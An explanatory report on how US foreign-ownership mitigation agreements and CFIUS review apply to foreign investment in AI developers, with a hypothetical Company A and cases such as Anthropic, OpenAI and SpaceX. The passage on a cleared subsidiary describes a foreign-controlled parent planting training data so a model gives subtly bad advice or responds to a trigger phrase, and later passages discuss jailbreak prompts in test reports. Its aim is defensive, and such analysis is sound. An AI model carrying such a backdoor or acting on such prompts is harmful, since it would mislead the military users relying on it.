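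Congress removed the requirement for certain allied-owned companies under an SSA in section 842 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and the department put the change into its rules through a Federal Register (2020) notice. The exemption covers US subsidiaries whose parent companies are all in the "national technology and industrial base", which the law defines as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. It would not help SoftBank, GIC or MGX if one of them gained control of an American AI developer, because Japan, Singapore and the UAE are outside the group.

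### Proxy agreements and voting trusts

A proxy agreement also applies when a foreign owner has a majority or effective control, but it removes the owner from running the company. The owner hands its voting rights to three proxy holders, who are cleared US citizens with no previous ties to the owner or the company. All three join the board, only they can elect its other members, and the owner has no inside director.

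The proxy holders act as if they owned the shares, with five exceptions. They need the owner's consent to sell the company or a large part of its assets, pledge its assets or stock as security, merge or reorganize it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. These exceptions protect the value of the investment but give the owner no say over which products the company develops or which contracts it takes.

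A voting trust agreement works almost identically, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. The owner keeps its financial interest as the trust's beneficiary. The government gets much the same protection either way, so an investor has little reason to give up title.

Neither a proxy agreement nor a voting trust limits the company's access to classified information, so the company needs no national interest determination. This is the main reason to choose one if the company wants Top Secret or intelligence contracts. Under the government-wide rule, either one can also cancel out control by a foreign government. This matters for a state fund because a separate law generally bars the Pentagon, unless it grants a waiver, from awarding a contract that requires proscribed information to a company a foreign government controls. *Disclosure of Ownership or Control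 by a Foreign Government* (2022), a contract provision, defines that control to include the power to appoint officers or most of the board, even if the government never uses it.

A company that buys an AI developer for its technology would usually want to combine research teams, share computing capacity and direct the development of future models. A proxy agreement allows very little of this, because the developer must have the organization and finances to survive as an independent business. A fund that wants only a financial return gives up less, but it is unlikely to have wanted a majority stake.

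If a company under FOCI cannot or will not accept any instrument, its only remaining option is a limited clearance for a single contract. The agency awarding the contract must request it from DCSA and state that the company's access is essential. A limited clearance normally requires a security agreement between the United States and the investor's country. It cannot cover proscribed information if a foreign government owns or controls the company.

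### How many agreements exist

DCSA does not appear to publish the number of agreements of each type, so outsiders cannot tell how often it accepts an SSA where it might have insisted on a proxy agreement. But figures in GAO's audit imply an upper limit on the total. DCSA oversaw 12,519 cleared facilities in fiscal year 2023, and about a third of them were due for a security review every 12 months. That third includes all facilities under FOCI mitigation, along with others authorized to hold classified material, so fewer than about 4,200 facilities were under mitigation. The number of agreements is probably lower still, because one company can have many facilities.

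The cost of the agreements is just as unclear. The department treated mitigation costs as outside the scope of its proposed rule and gave no estimate.

### Company A in three situations

Suppose Company A is seeking Top Secret work and its board consists of six Americans and the Japanese company's director. The Gulf fund has an observer but no votes.

As things stand, an SCA is the likely instrument, because the Japanese company does not control Company A but has a right to a board seat. Company A would add an outside director, bringing the board to eight, and set up a government security committee. It would not need a national interest determination, because that requirement comes with an SSA.

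The Gulf fund is harder to classify because Part 117 refers to an investor's right to "representation" on the board and does not say whether an observer counts. The Japanese seat already calls for an SCA, so DCSA could leave that question open and add terms for the fund, such as a rule that its observer leaves the room when classified contracts come up. If the Gulf fund were the only foreign investor, whether Company A needed a board resolution or an SCA could depend on whether an observer counts as representation.

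Suppose the Gulf fund's observer becomes a director. The standard instrument would still be an SCA, because the fund's contract gives it a board seat but it has no votes as a shareholder. Kitzman describes outside directors as balancing inside directors, so DCSA might well ask for a second outside director. The board would then have ten members: six of the original Americans, two inside directors and two outside directors.

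The instrument has the same name as before, but the fund's representative can now vote on the budget, the choice of chief executive and the release of new models. DCSA would also have to consider that this director answers to a foreign government. It could ask for tighter terms than it wanted for the Japanese company, or tell Company A that the seat is incompatible with a Top Secret clearance. Company A would be wise to find out DCSA's position before it promises the seat, because the fund may want compensation if it has to give the seat up later.

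In the third case, a foreign buyer acquires 55 percent of the voting shares from American shareholders. It has 41.25 million of the 75 million votes but owns only about 41 percent of the whole company, because it has none of the non-voting shares. The buyer controls Company A, so an SCA is no longer enough, and the choice of instrument depends largely on who the buyer is.

| Buyer of 55 percent of the votes | Likely instrument | Top Secret work |
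|---|---|---|
| British company with only British parents | SSA | Possible without a national interest determination |
| Private Japanese company | SSA or proxy agreement | Under an SSA, needs a favorable determination; under a proxy agreement, does not |
| Gulf state fund | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Possible if DCSA accepts that the arrangement ends the foreign government's control |

Under an SSA with the standard seven-member board, the buyer would get at most two seats, and perhaps only one if the existing Japanese investor kept its own. Three outside directors and two cleared officers would fill the rest. Under a proxy agreement, the buyer would have no seats. The three proxy holders would cast its 41.25 million votes, enough to elect the rest of the board in an ordinary majority vote. The existing Japanese investor would probably have to give up its director too, unless DCSA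 wrote a special agreement combining two instruments.

The Gulf fund could reasonably ask why it should pay for a majority stake if someone else will vote the shares. It might withdraw from the deal, or it might propose that Company A move its classified work into a subsidiary and leave the rest of the business under the fund's control.

### A separately cleared subsidiary

Company A could set up a subsidiary, A Federal, to hold its classified contracts. A Federal would have its own board, cleared staff and computers, and would run a copy of Company A's model on a classified network. Because DCSA clears parents and subsidiaries separately, it could place the outside directors or proxy holders on A Federal's board and leave Company A's board unchanged. This depends on DCSA agreeing that Company A itself needs no clearance. Otherwise, Company A would need a clearance at least as high as A Federal's,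 and most of the advantage would disappear.

The arrangement suits almost everyone involved. The foreign investor keeps its rights in the commercial business, where most of the money is. Company A avoids putting all its employees and products under security rules meant for a small part of its work. The government gets a clear boundary around its information, with directors it has approved inside that boundary.

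For an ordinary defense manufacturer, this boundary can enclose nearly everything sensitive, including the drawings, the factory and the workers. It encloses less for an AI developer whose parent trains the model, because the weights are on Company A's computers before they reach A Federal. Company A's staff can use them there, and its board decides who gets access. A foreign owner that obtained a copy from Company A would have essentially the same model as the military, without whatever A Federal had added from classified data. The owner could search that copy for weaknesses at leisure and might then know how to mislead the military's version.

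The parent could also change the model. Someone at Company A might add training data that made it give subtly bad advice on certain subjects, or behave differently when its input contained a particular phrase. A Federal would receive the altered model as a routine update. Its engineers could test the update before installing it, but they might not find a deliberately hidden flaw. Keeping classified information away from Company A would not prevent this, because the harm comes from what the parent sends to the subsidiary.

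A Federal would also depend on Company A for new versions. A foreign owner in control of the parent could delay them, raise their price or stop supplying them. That power falls within the definition of FOCI because it could harm the performance of a classified contract, even if no secret leaks. The dependence would be especially awkward under a proxy agreement, which requires the cleared company to be able to operate independently of its foreign owner. A subsidiary without the means to train its own model might not meet that condition.

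Company A could reduce the dependence by giving A Federal a permanent license to each model it receives, with a full copy of the weights and the technical records needed to maintain it. A Federal could then keep working if the parent cut it off, though its model would soon be out of date. To protect the training itself, DCSA would have to put conditions on the parent, such as limits on who can alter a model intended for A Federal. Part 117 lets DCSA require a plan for services exchanged between a cleared company and its foreign owner's affiliates. But the closer such a plan comes to the parent's main research, the less the foreign investor gains from a separate subsidiary.

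The section 847 rule could give the department another way to reach the parent, Company A. If Company A supplied models to A Federal under a subcontract worth more than $5 million, it might itself have to disclose its owners and mitigate any FOCI. But if Company A sold the same models to businesses, the commercial exemption would probably apply, and the rule would not cover Company A unless the designated official found a risk.

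## Boards, communications and access to models under a mitigation agreement

A mitigation agreement is a contract among the cleared company, its foreign owner and the Department of Defense. DCSA's published template for the stricter kind, the *Proxy Agreement*, assumes that one foreign shareholder owns all the voting stock, so DCSA has to adapt it for a company with many investors. The terms a company signs may also differ from the public version. Verstein (2018), a law professor who interviewed officials, lawyers and directors, reports in *The Corporate Governance of National Security* that one government negotiator kept what he called the "real" template on his own computer. Verstein also heard many complaints that the agency would hardly change its forms.

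In 2015 the agency told Verstein that 393 companies had agreements that changed their boards. Proxy holders ran 76 of these companies. At the other 317, the foreign investor had at least one director of its own.

### Appointing and removing directors

The foreign owner nominates the first three proxy holders, and DCSA must approve them. When a proxy holder leaves, the other two nominate a successor, and the owner may not suggest a name. The owner has 20 days to veto a nominee and need not give a reason. But if it vetoes three in a row, the third nominee takes the seat once DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals to DCSA for reasonable cause.

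The owner can dismiss a proxy holder for gross negligence or willful misconduct after giving DCSA 20 days' notice. With DCSA's permission, it can also dismiss one who breaks the agreement or fails to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. A disagreement about strategy is not grounds for dismissal. The owner negotiates the proxy holders' pay at the start and cannot change it during their tenure, so it cannot influence them with raises or pay cuts.

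Outside directors, who serve under SCAs and SSAs, have similar protection. The foreign parent nominates them and DCSA vets them, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The company ordinarily needs DCSA's consent and an approved successor to remove one. A former senior official told Verstein they knew of no removal in their five years in the job. Other interviewees described directors who kept their seats despite poor performance, including a retired officer who did not know how to use a laptop. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) warns that a problematic outside director may complain to the government about improper control.

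This job security is justified because it keeps the owner from replacing directors who refuse it access with directors who would grant it. But a poorly chosen director could do more harm at an AI developer than at most contractors, because the technology can change a great deal during a five-year term.

In *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), the Defense Security Service, renamed DCSA in 2019, set out plans to assess each board's mix of skills, including its knowledge of the company's technology, and to withdraw approval from directors who were no longer effective. The agency also expected to reject most nominees who already sat on more than three other boards. Verstein had found some directors serving on ten or more.

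An AI developer may struggle to find candidates who meet the independence rule and understand how companies train models. An expert from a rival developer could qualify but might have a different conflict of interest. DCSA can make an exception for someone whose past ties are old or minor.

During the Second World War, the government took over General Dyestuff, a chemical company with German ties. It removed 80 percent of the board, including the president, Ernst Halbach, whom officials regarded as a cover for the enemy. The new managers knew too little about the business, so the government brought Halbach back as a consultant. Verstein argues that one purpose of FOCI boards is to avoid this problem by giving trusted Americans experience at foreign-owned contractors in peacetime.

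### Counting the votes

Under an SSA, the outside directors must outnumber the inside directors, as the Defense Security Service's *FOCI Action Plan* states, but they do not always have a majority of the board. With one cleared officer and one inside director, the usual three outside directors have three votes out of five. With two cleared officers and two inside directors, they have only three out of seven, so the officers' votes decide the outcome if the outside and inside directors vote as opposing blocs.

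Under Delaware's default quorum and voting rules, a majority of the directors must be present, and a majority of those present decides. Three outside directors on a board of seven could not hold a valid meeting alone, but if one officer joined them, they could pass a motion by three votes to one. A company's bylaws or its agreement with DCSA can set a different rule.

Under the proxy template, the three proxy holders can elect and remove other directors, and two of them make a quorum. They must meet at least four times a year, and each must normally attend at least half the meetings. They can act without a meeting if all three sign.

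The one outside director on Company A's eight-member board cannot block a budget or a model release. Their influence comes mostly from the government security committee and being able to go directly to DCSA.

### The government security committee

Cleared officers also sit on this committee, so with an SSA board of seven, the outside directors hold three of the committee's five seats. But at Company A, a single outside director could be in the minority on the committee if two cleared officers sat on the board.

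Two employees advise the committee. The facility security officer runs the security program day to day, and the technology control officer handles export-controlled information. Under the proxy template, the company cannot dismiss the security officer without the consent of the committee's chair, who must be a proxy holder. This makes it harder for a chief executive to fire a security officer who raises unwelcome questions.

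The chief executive and the committee's chair also send DCSA a joint report every year. It covers breaches of the agreement, changes in management, foreign lenders, major foreign sources of income, and any transfer of classified or export-controlled information to the owner's group. Each committee member signs a certificate acknowledging that the government is relying on them personally.

### What the owner still decides

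Under a proxy agreement, the owner can force as well as veto the few actions reserved to it, such as a merger. If it requests one in writing, the proxy holders must do what is needed to approve it. An owner that dislikes how the proxy holders run an AI developer therefore cannot change the company's research plans, but it can have the company merged or dissolved, subject to US law. It can also sell its shares after telling DCSA.

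The proxy holders need the owner's consent to pledge the company's assets, except to raise working capital or money for capital improvements. They could therefore probably mortgage one data center to build another without asking the owner. For an AI developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing, that could be the largest financial decision it makes.

The template does not mention model weights. Selling the company's only copy of a model would presumably require consent, because it would count as disposing of a capital asset. Publishing the weights for anyone to download might not require consent, though it could destroy much of the value the owner paid for. An investor's lawyers would want to settle this question before signing.

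### Loyalty to the company and to the country

Directors of an American company ordinarily owe their loyalty to the company and all its shareholders. The proxy template instead requires proxy holders to act first in the US national interest and then, where the two do not conflict, in the interests of the company and its shareholders. They must also take the care an ordinarily prudent person would. Verstein found a similar ranking for outside directors in an internal SCA template.

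Verstein points out that, taken literally, this could oblige directors to accept an enormous cost to the company for a trivial gain in security. The government's other descriptions are milder. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* asks directors to serve the company's best interests in a way consistent with national security. The 2018 paper says FOCI boards must be ready to serve "multiple masters". It warns that a board of only security experts could ruin the business and so deprive the government of the technology it wanted to protect.

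It is also uncertain whether a contract can override the duties that state law imposes on directors. The template provides that the agreement prevails where the two conflict, but Verstein describes those duties as only "purportedly" preempted. Shareholders who objected to a decision would face another obstacle, because the company and the foreign owner must cover proxy holders' legal costs and liabilities except in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

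Suppose Company A wants to build a data center in the Gulf for its commercial models, and the plan is profitable and involves no classified information. An outside director who thought the data center would strengthen a rival of the United States might feel bound to vote against it, because the "national interest" covers much more than protecting classified contracts. The other directors could still approve the plan. DCSA would have grounds to intervene only if the plan affected classified or export-controlled information or Company A's classified work.

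Verstein mainly criticizes these boards for weakening accountability without clearly improving security. He argues that the government often pays for the resulting inefficiency through higher contract prices. He would use such boards less often, but make them available for some American-owned companies with large foreign interests, such as Boeing.

Later scholars disagree about whether company boards should do this work. Slawotsky (2024), in *U.S. Corporate Director Responsibilities to Oversee National Security Threats*, argues that directors should treat national security as "mission critical" under Delaware's Caremark doctrine, which lets shareholders sue directors who fail to oversee serious risks. If courts agreed, all of Company A's directors would owe the company a duty to watch for security threats, whereas an outside director has also made a promise to the government.

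*National Security and the New Command Economy* warns that relying on companies to carry out security policy reduces transparency and gives both companies and the government incentives to break the law. Milhaupt (2025) also considers private companies poorly suited to be instruments of state rivalry. These objections seem stronger for broad questions, such as where to build data centers, than for a narrow task like keeping a foreign owner away from classified files.

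### Controlling contact with the owner

Several written plans govern the company's dealings with its owner and the owner's other companies, which the template calls affiliates. The electronic communications plan covers email, telephone, video calls and messaging. It must include a diagram showing which networks the company shares and which it keeps separate. The plan must prevent leaks and stop the owner from using ordinary messages to steer classified work.

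The technology control plan protects classified and export-controlled information from anyone without permission to see it. Typical measures are badges, escorts, separate work areas and staff briefings. Other rules cover visits, shared services and premises.

| Contact with the owner or its affiliates | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Business visit or meeting, anywhere in the world | A designated proxy holder, in advance |
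| Visits of more than 30 business days in a row, or 200 days in a year | DCSA as well |
| Sharing employees | DCSA |
| Using the same outside supplier, such as an IT or law firm | A majority of the security committee, though DCSA can reverse the decision |
| Contracts or joint research on market terms | A majority of the security committee |
| Other shared products or services | DCSA |
| Sharing premises | DCSA |

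Staff can meet affiliates' employees socially without approval, but they must report it afterward. Proxy holders meet the owner once a year, or more often if all three agree, and DCSA approves the agenda in advance. An SSA is less strict and allows routine business visits, and the security committee decides how much notice they need.

The owner may receive financial data and send written questions about it, and the company answers them through the proxy holders. Affiliates may not hire the company's employees without the security committee's approval. This rule could be especially useful at an AI developer, because a researcher who moves to the owner's laboratory brings knowledge of how the company trains its models.

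The template defines affiliates as every entity that the ultimate parent controls and every entity under common control with it. If a Gulf state fund were the ultimate parent, the affiliates could include a telephone company, an airline and an AI company. The committee would then have to approve the sale of a chatbot subscription to the airline as a commercial arrangement. DCSA would probably need to simplify the rule for small, routine sales.

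### Experience at BAE, DRS and other contractors

BAE Systems, the American subsidiary of a British defense company, has long worked under an SSA. In 2012, when its parent was discussing a merger, an industry official said BAE executives would regard any threat to the SSA as a "deal breaker". That year the subsidiary chose Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, to chair its board.

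BAE's record also shows that an agreement does not guarantee openness. The company, which worked on the F-35 fighter, had promised the government frequent, detailed disclosures. According to Verstein, it withheld security audit reports for two years, falsely claiming they were legally privileged. There were fears that foreign companies had gained unauthorized control over parts of the design, but the withheld reports do not prove that they did.

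An Italian group bought DRS Technologies, an American defense electronics company now called Leonardo DRS, in 2008. Shareholders sued, alleging that managers had favored a foreign buyer because it would be an absentee owner that could not easily fire them. A New Jersey appeals court rejected the argument in 2012, reasoning that the existing directors could not become outside directors because the rules bar people with previous ties to the company. Verstein replies that the executives could still have kept their jobs and faced less scrutiny, so those who were also directors had a selfish reason to prefer a foreign buyer.

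A mitigation agreement can also shield the owner from liability. In a 2013 case about the security contractor Aegis, a court found that the foreign parent was not responsible for its subsidiary's alleged wrongdoing. The parent owned all of the subsidiary, and two of the parent's directors sat on the subsidiary's board. But the court took the agreement as evidence that the parent had too little influence to be liable.

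A failed sale provides the clearest evidence of what an investor will pay for control. In 1992 the French company Thomson-CSF offered $450 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American manufacturer. Thomson expected a special security agreement (SSA), but the government wanted a proxy agreement. Thomson withdrew because it wanted to approve budgets and have a say in the chief executive's pay and retention. The next-best offer was $385 million. Verstein treats the $65 million difference as a rough measure of the cost of mitigation, but acknowledges that Thomson might have bid high because it wanted American secrets.

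Proxy holders have not always been independent in practice. Government auditors found one whose consulting company did substantial business with the foreign investor. At another company, a proxy holder became chief executive, with a salary almost six times his fee as proxy holder. This broke the proxy agreement, but he kept both positions even after the agency learned of it.

Security inspection results for companies under FOCI mitigation are mixed. In fiscal year 2014, about 19 percent of them were rated "commendable", compared with 17 percent of contractors generally two years earlier. But in a 2011 report, 1.7 percent of FOCI companies had poor ratings and only 0.7 percent of others did. Companies under mitigation receive closer government attention and may face greater threats, so neither comparison isolates the effect of their boards.

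### Who may use Company A's models

The weights of a model that Company A adapts with classified data would be classified or need the same protection. The weights of its commercial model might fall outside the standard terms, depending on the export rules in force. If they did, DCSA or the security committee would have to write specific restrictions on them.

Such restrictions are needed because a director's ordinary right to company information is broad. A Delaware court quoted by Verstein called it "essentially unfettered". Company A might agree on restrictions like these with DCSA.

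| Material | Foreign-national researchers | Inside director and Gulf fund's observer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and test results of the military version | No access | No access |
| Commercial model's weights | Only if their work requires it and export rules allow it | No access |
| Training code | Only if their work requires it and export rules allow it | No access |
| Commercial model's test results | Yes, if export rules allow it | Summaries that omit ways to defeat the safeguards |
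| Accounts and revenue forecasts | Only if their work requires it | Yes |

Cleared Americans would also need a reason to use the military version, since a clearance alone does not give them access to everything classified. To guard against sabotage, Company A should separate permission to read the weights from permission to change them. A second engineer could check and record each change, so that investigators could later find out who made it.

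Test results need careful handling because a report might include the exact prompts that make a model give dangerous instructions or ignore its operator. A foreign investor could use those prompts against a military version of the model if it shared the same weakness. If the prompts are withheld, the investor could still learn the overall score, which is usually enough to judge whether the product is competitive.

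Investor briefings pose a similar problem because they can mix ordinary financial information, such as revenue, customers and the cost of computing, with technical information, such as a description of a new training method on a slide about future profits. Company A could prepare two sets of board papers and have the security officer check the set that goes to the Japanese director and the Gulf observer.

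The technology control plan also applies to foreign-national researchers, although most have no connection with the foreign owner. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, though permanent residents are generally exempt. If the government put a commercial model's weights under such controls, some researchers might need a license to continue their everyday work.

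Company A could keep these researchers on its commercial models and put the classified work on a separate network. That would protect the secrets, but the researchers who understood a model best might be unable to help when the military version failed. They could investigate only if cleared colleagues could reproduce the fault in the commercial model.

The template's rule on shared suppliers fits cloud computing awkwardly. If Company A and one of the Gulf fund's companies both rented computers from the same large American provider, a literal reading of the rule would require a committee vote. Separate accounts and contracts would probably satisfy DCSA, which normally considers such separation.

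A data center in the Gulf is a harder case if one of the fund's companies runs it. The operator's staff could get physical access to the machines that hold the weights. Encryption would reduce the risk, but the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Company A would need a network plan and probably DCSA's approval of the shared site. But if Company A called the deal a commercial contract on market terms, the template would leave approval of the contract to the security committee. DCSA might reasonably insist on approving the contract too.

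If Company A used the affiliate's technology in classified work, it would also have to notify the agency that awarded the contract, unless the agency had declined such notices. An independent American operator in the same city would avoid most of these FOCI rules, because they depend more on ownership than on location. Export controls could still apply to the weights.

None of these measures would stop a hacker with no connection to the investor. Verstein argues that board changes do little about cyberattacks, a growing source of leaks, and may distract companies from them. For an AI developer, whose most valuable secret is a set of files, strong computer security is at least as important as the choice of directors.

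### Founders, trusts and foundations

The agreements are designed for companies that shareholders control through the board. At several AI developers, someone other than the shareholders holds much of that power. This can reduce foreign influence, since an investor with many shares may still be unable to choose the directors. It also means that DCSA could not secure the usual protections by negotiating with the foreign investor alone.

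A foreign fund could own a large stake in Anthropic without controlling either the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally elects most of the board, or the founders' share, which carries a majority of votes on other matters. DCSA would first ask whether any of the trustees or the founders behind that share were foreign citizens. If none were, an SCA might be enough even for a large investor with a board seat.

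Adding an outside director could upset the balance of power on Anthropic's board. If the trust elected four of seven directors, an eighth chosen by someone else would leave it with exactly half the seats. The trust could elect the outside director itself, but that person would have promised to put the US national interest first and might disagree with the other trust-elected directors if the company wanted to refuse a military use of its models.

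The outside director could keep a foreign investor's representative away from classified plans, insist on limits to investor briefings and report violations to DCSA, but could not force Anthropic to accept a contract or stop it from releasing a commercial model. A proxy agreement would also work differently at Anthropic. The template assumes that proxy holders voting a foreign owner's shares can elect most of the board, but proxy holders voting ordinary shares in Anthropic could not do so unless the trust gave up its rights.

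The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace the directors of OpenAI's business. To protect an outside director, DCSA would need the foundation's promise not to remove that person without approval. DCSA would also have to decide whether the foundation's own directors needed clearances or should stay away from classified matters.

The OpenAI foundation has a safety committee that can hold back a model. If the committee's members had no security clearances, they could not see the results of classified tests, and an outside director who learned of a serious fault could not describe it to them, which could weaken safety oversight. The director could press OpenAI's management to fix the fault but could not order the foundation to delay a release. Clearing some of the committee's members would help, provided they also had a need to know.

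Elon Musk holds roughly 82 percent of the votes at SpaceX. He is a US citizen, so these votes do not count as foreign control, but they would ordinarily be enough to elect or dismiss every director. If SpaceX and DCSA signed an SCA, it would have to limit Musk's power to remove the outside director, or the position would offer little protection.

An outside director at SpaceX could ask who was behind an investment fund, object to a foreign investor's visit, and make sure that xAI's engineers kept classified work separate. The director could not outvote Musk on the company's strategy, its foreign customers or the release of a new model. Even the security committee could depend on Musk's consent, because the proxy template requires the committee's rules to go into the company's charter documents, and a similar term in an SCA could require a shareholder vote that Musk would decide.

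## Deciding whether CFIUS has jurisdiction over an investment in an AI developer

CFIUS can review an investment in an AI developer only if the deal fits a category in its Part 800 regulations. Lawyers for the company and the investor normally decide this themselves by working through five questions:

1. Is the investor a foreign person?
2. Could the deal give the investor control of a US business?
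3. If not, is the company a TID US business, meaning one that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data?
4. If so, would the investor get a board or observer seat, certain technical information, or a part in certain decisions?
5. If CFIUS can review the deal, must the parties file?

CFIUS staff will talk to the parties before a filing, but the committee gives no advisory opinions on whether it has jurisdiction or whether filing is mandatory, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*. The parties therefore bear the risk of misjudging either question.

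### Foreign persons and control

A foreign person is a foreign national, government or company, or any business that one of these controls, so an American subsidiary of SoftBank would count. A fund's place of registration matters less than who runs it. A Cayman Islands fund that an American general partner directs from New York is generally not a foreign person, unless a foreign investor controls it.

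Part 800's test for control considers decisions such as selling the main assets, moving research facilities, approving the budget, choosing new lines of business and appointing senior managers. It sets no minimum shareholding, so an investor with 5 percent of the shares and a contractual veto over the budget might have control. Some common protections for minority investors do not count as control by themselves, including a veto over the sale of all the company's assets and a right to buy more shares to avoid dilution.

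CFIUS has jurisdiction over any investment that could give a foreign person control of the business, whatever the business does. This rule does not cover an investor that holds 10 percent or less of the votes and invests solely for passive purposes. An investor with the right to appoint a director is not passive, however small its stake. At SpaceX, where the founder holds much of the power, or Anthropic, where a trust does, a minority investor would need unusual contract rights to gain control.

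### Rights that bring in a smaller investment

CFIUS can also review a "covered investment", which gives a foreign person certain rights in a TID US business without control. Any one of three rights is enough, according to the text of the rule in FindLaw's *Covered investment*:

- access to material nonpublic technical information
- a seat on the board, an observer at its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
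- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about sensitive personal data, critical technologies or critical infrastructure

CFIUS jurisdiction does not require a minimum stake. The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* gives an example in which a foreign company buys 4 percent of a manufacturer of critical technology and gets the right to send an observer to board meetings, which makes the purchase a covered investment.

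Under Part 800, an observer seat counts regardless of what the observer hears, but a right to technical information counts only if the information is needed to develop or produce a critical technology, or reveals how critical infrastructure is designed or run. Suppose a developer is a TID US business only because it holds personal data, and its models are not critical technologies. An investor with no seat could then receive a copy of the model weights without making a covered investment.

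Investors from four "excepted foreign states" (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) are exempt from the covered investment rules if they meet further conditions. For example, at least three-quarters of an investing company's directors, and every shareholder with 10 percent or more of its votes, must come from those countries or the United States. A London company would not qualify if a Gulf fund held 20 percent of its votes. CFIUS can still review a deal that gives an excepted investor control.

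Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states are not on the list. The Treasury is developing a Known Investor Program to speed up reviews for some trusted investors, but Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) warns against describing it as a change in CFIUS's jurisdiction. A Gulf fund that joined the program would still have to answer the same five questions.

### Foreign money in American funds

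A Gulf state can supply most of the money in an American fund without bringing the fund's investments under CFIUS review. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* sets the conditions for a foreign limited partner that sits on a fund's advisory committee. An American general partner must manage the fund exclusively. The committee must not be able to approve or block investments, and the foreign partner must not have sole power to choose or dismiss the general partner or set its pay. The foreign partner also must not have access to technical information or any of the other rights that define a covered investment.

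Suppose again that a Gulf state supplies 60 percent of the money in an American fund that owns 10 percent of a developer. If the arrangement meets these conditions, the state's 6 percent economic interest is not a covered investment. It becomes one if the developer makes critical technology and sends the state material nonpublic technical information, even though the state still has no vote.

CFIUS requires parties that file to provide detailed information about direct and indirect foreign investors, including a fund's limited partners, according to *CFIUS Issues Guidance On Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors* (Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues, 2023).

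### Personal data and critical infrastructure

Holding personal data is the easiest way for an AI developer to become a TID US business. A business qualifies if, at any point in the previous 12 months, it held identifiable data in certain sensitive categories on more than a million people. The categories include health, location, biometric data and signs of financial distress. FindLaw's example is a credit reporting agency with consumer reports on more than a million people.

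Having a million users is not enough, because names and email addresses are not on the list. Chatbot conversations are harder to classify. Part 800's category for private messages covers only services whose main purpose is to let people communicate with each other. But many people tell chatbots about their symptoms, medicines and moods, and data relating to a person's health is on the list. A developer with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly holds such data on more than a million of them. CFIUS keeps its cases secret, so no public ruling confirms this reading.

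Anonymizing data helps keep a deal outside CFIUS jurisdiction only if neither party can reverse it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identifiable data* excludes encrypted data unless the business can decrypt it and identify people. A chatbot company can usually do both, because its model has to process the unencrypted text.

The million-person threshold does not apply to a business that tailors its products to national security agencies or their staff. A developer that makes a special version of its product for the Pentagon could therefore qualify while holding sensitive data on far fewer people.

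Critical infrastructure is a less likely route to jurisdiction. An appendix to Part 800 lists the facilities and functions that count, which include data centers at the landing points of undersea cables but not ordinary data centers. A developer that owned a large power plant might qualify if the plant belonged to the main electricity grid. SpaceX qualifies more easily because the list includes satellite systems that serve the Defense Department directly.

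### When the parties must file

Filing is mandatory under two rules, both of which apply only to TID US businesses.

Under the foreign-government rule, the parties must file if the investor acquires at least 25 percent of the company's votes and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. If a general partner runs the investor, only the state's share of the general partner counts toward the 49 percent. The law firm Covington's *The New CFIUS* (2020) describes this as an important change in the final regulations. Gulf states easily meet the 49 percent threshold in their own funds, but those funds are unlikely to acquire 25 percent of a leading developer. A quarter of Anthropic was worth about $240 billion at its May 2026 valuation.

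The export-license rule applies to much smaller stakes. The parties must file if the investor gains control or makes a covered investment, and the company makes, designs or develops a critical technology that it would need a US license to export to the investor. The license test also applies to anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the votes in the investor. A 1 percent stake with a board observer seat can therefore require a filing.

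The export-license rule does not apply to excepted investors, funds run by American general partners that meet certain conditions, or foreign investors that hold their stake through a cleared company under a security control agreement or a stronger FOCI instrument. It also exempts technology that qualifies for certain export license exceptions, including one for encryption products. The encryption exception is useful to software companies because some encryption products are critical technologies and can make their developer a TID US business.

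The parties must file either a short declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before the deal closes. In 2025, 51 of the 140 declarations were mandatory, and CFIUS formally found two violations of the mandatory filing rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*. Two of the examples printed with the regulation still refer to an industry test that a 2020 amendment removed, so a company that relied on them could wrongly conclude that it didn't have to file.

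### Model weights on the export control list

The export-license rule makes the export status of AI models important to investors. eCFR's *Critical technologies* includes military items; goods and technology that the Commerce Department controls for reasons such as regional stability; and emerging technologies controlled under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An ordinary commercial model currently fits none of these categories, but some models did for a time, at least formally.

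In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created export classification 4E091 for model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* put the license requirement in the part of the export regulations that deals with regional stability.

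That made the weights critical technologies under Part 800. A developer with such a model would have been a TID US business even if it held no personal data. The license requirement was worldwide, so nearly every foreign investor taking a board or observer seat would have had to file. A Japanese investor probably could not have relied on the rule's exception for allied countries, because CFIUS disregards most export license exceptions when deciding whether an investor must file.

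The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it. In May 2025 Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the classification stayed in the regulations until the department formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

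For those 18 months, it was unclear whether the largest models were critical technologies for CFIUS purposes. Read literally, the definition covered them, because it depends on the control list and not on enforcement. But a company could argue that no license was required once the government had announced it would not enforce the rule. Neither the Treasury nor a court appears to have settled the question.

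CFIUS generally decides what counts as a critical technology as of the date the parties signed a binding agreement, so the removal of 4E091 in November does not settle whether CFIUS has jurisdiction over earlier deals. The large funding rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of 2026 all took place while 4E091 was still on the list. A foreign investor that received a board or observer seat in one of them would have had good reason to file.

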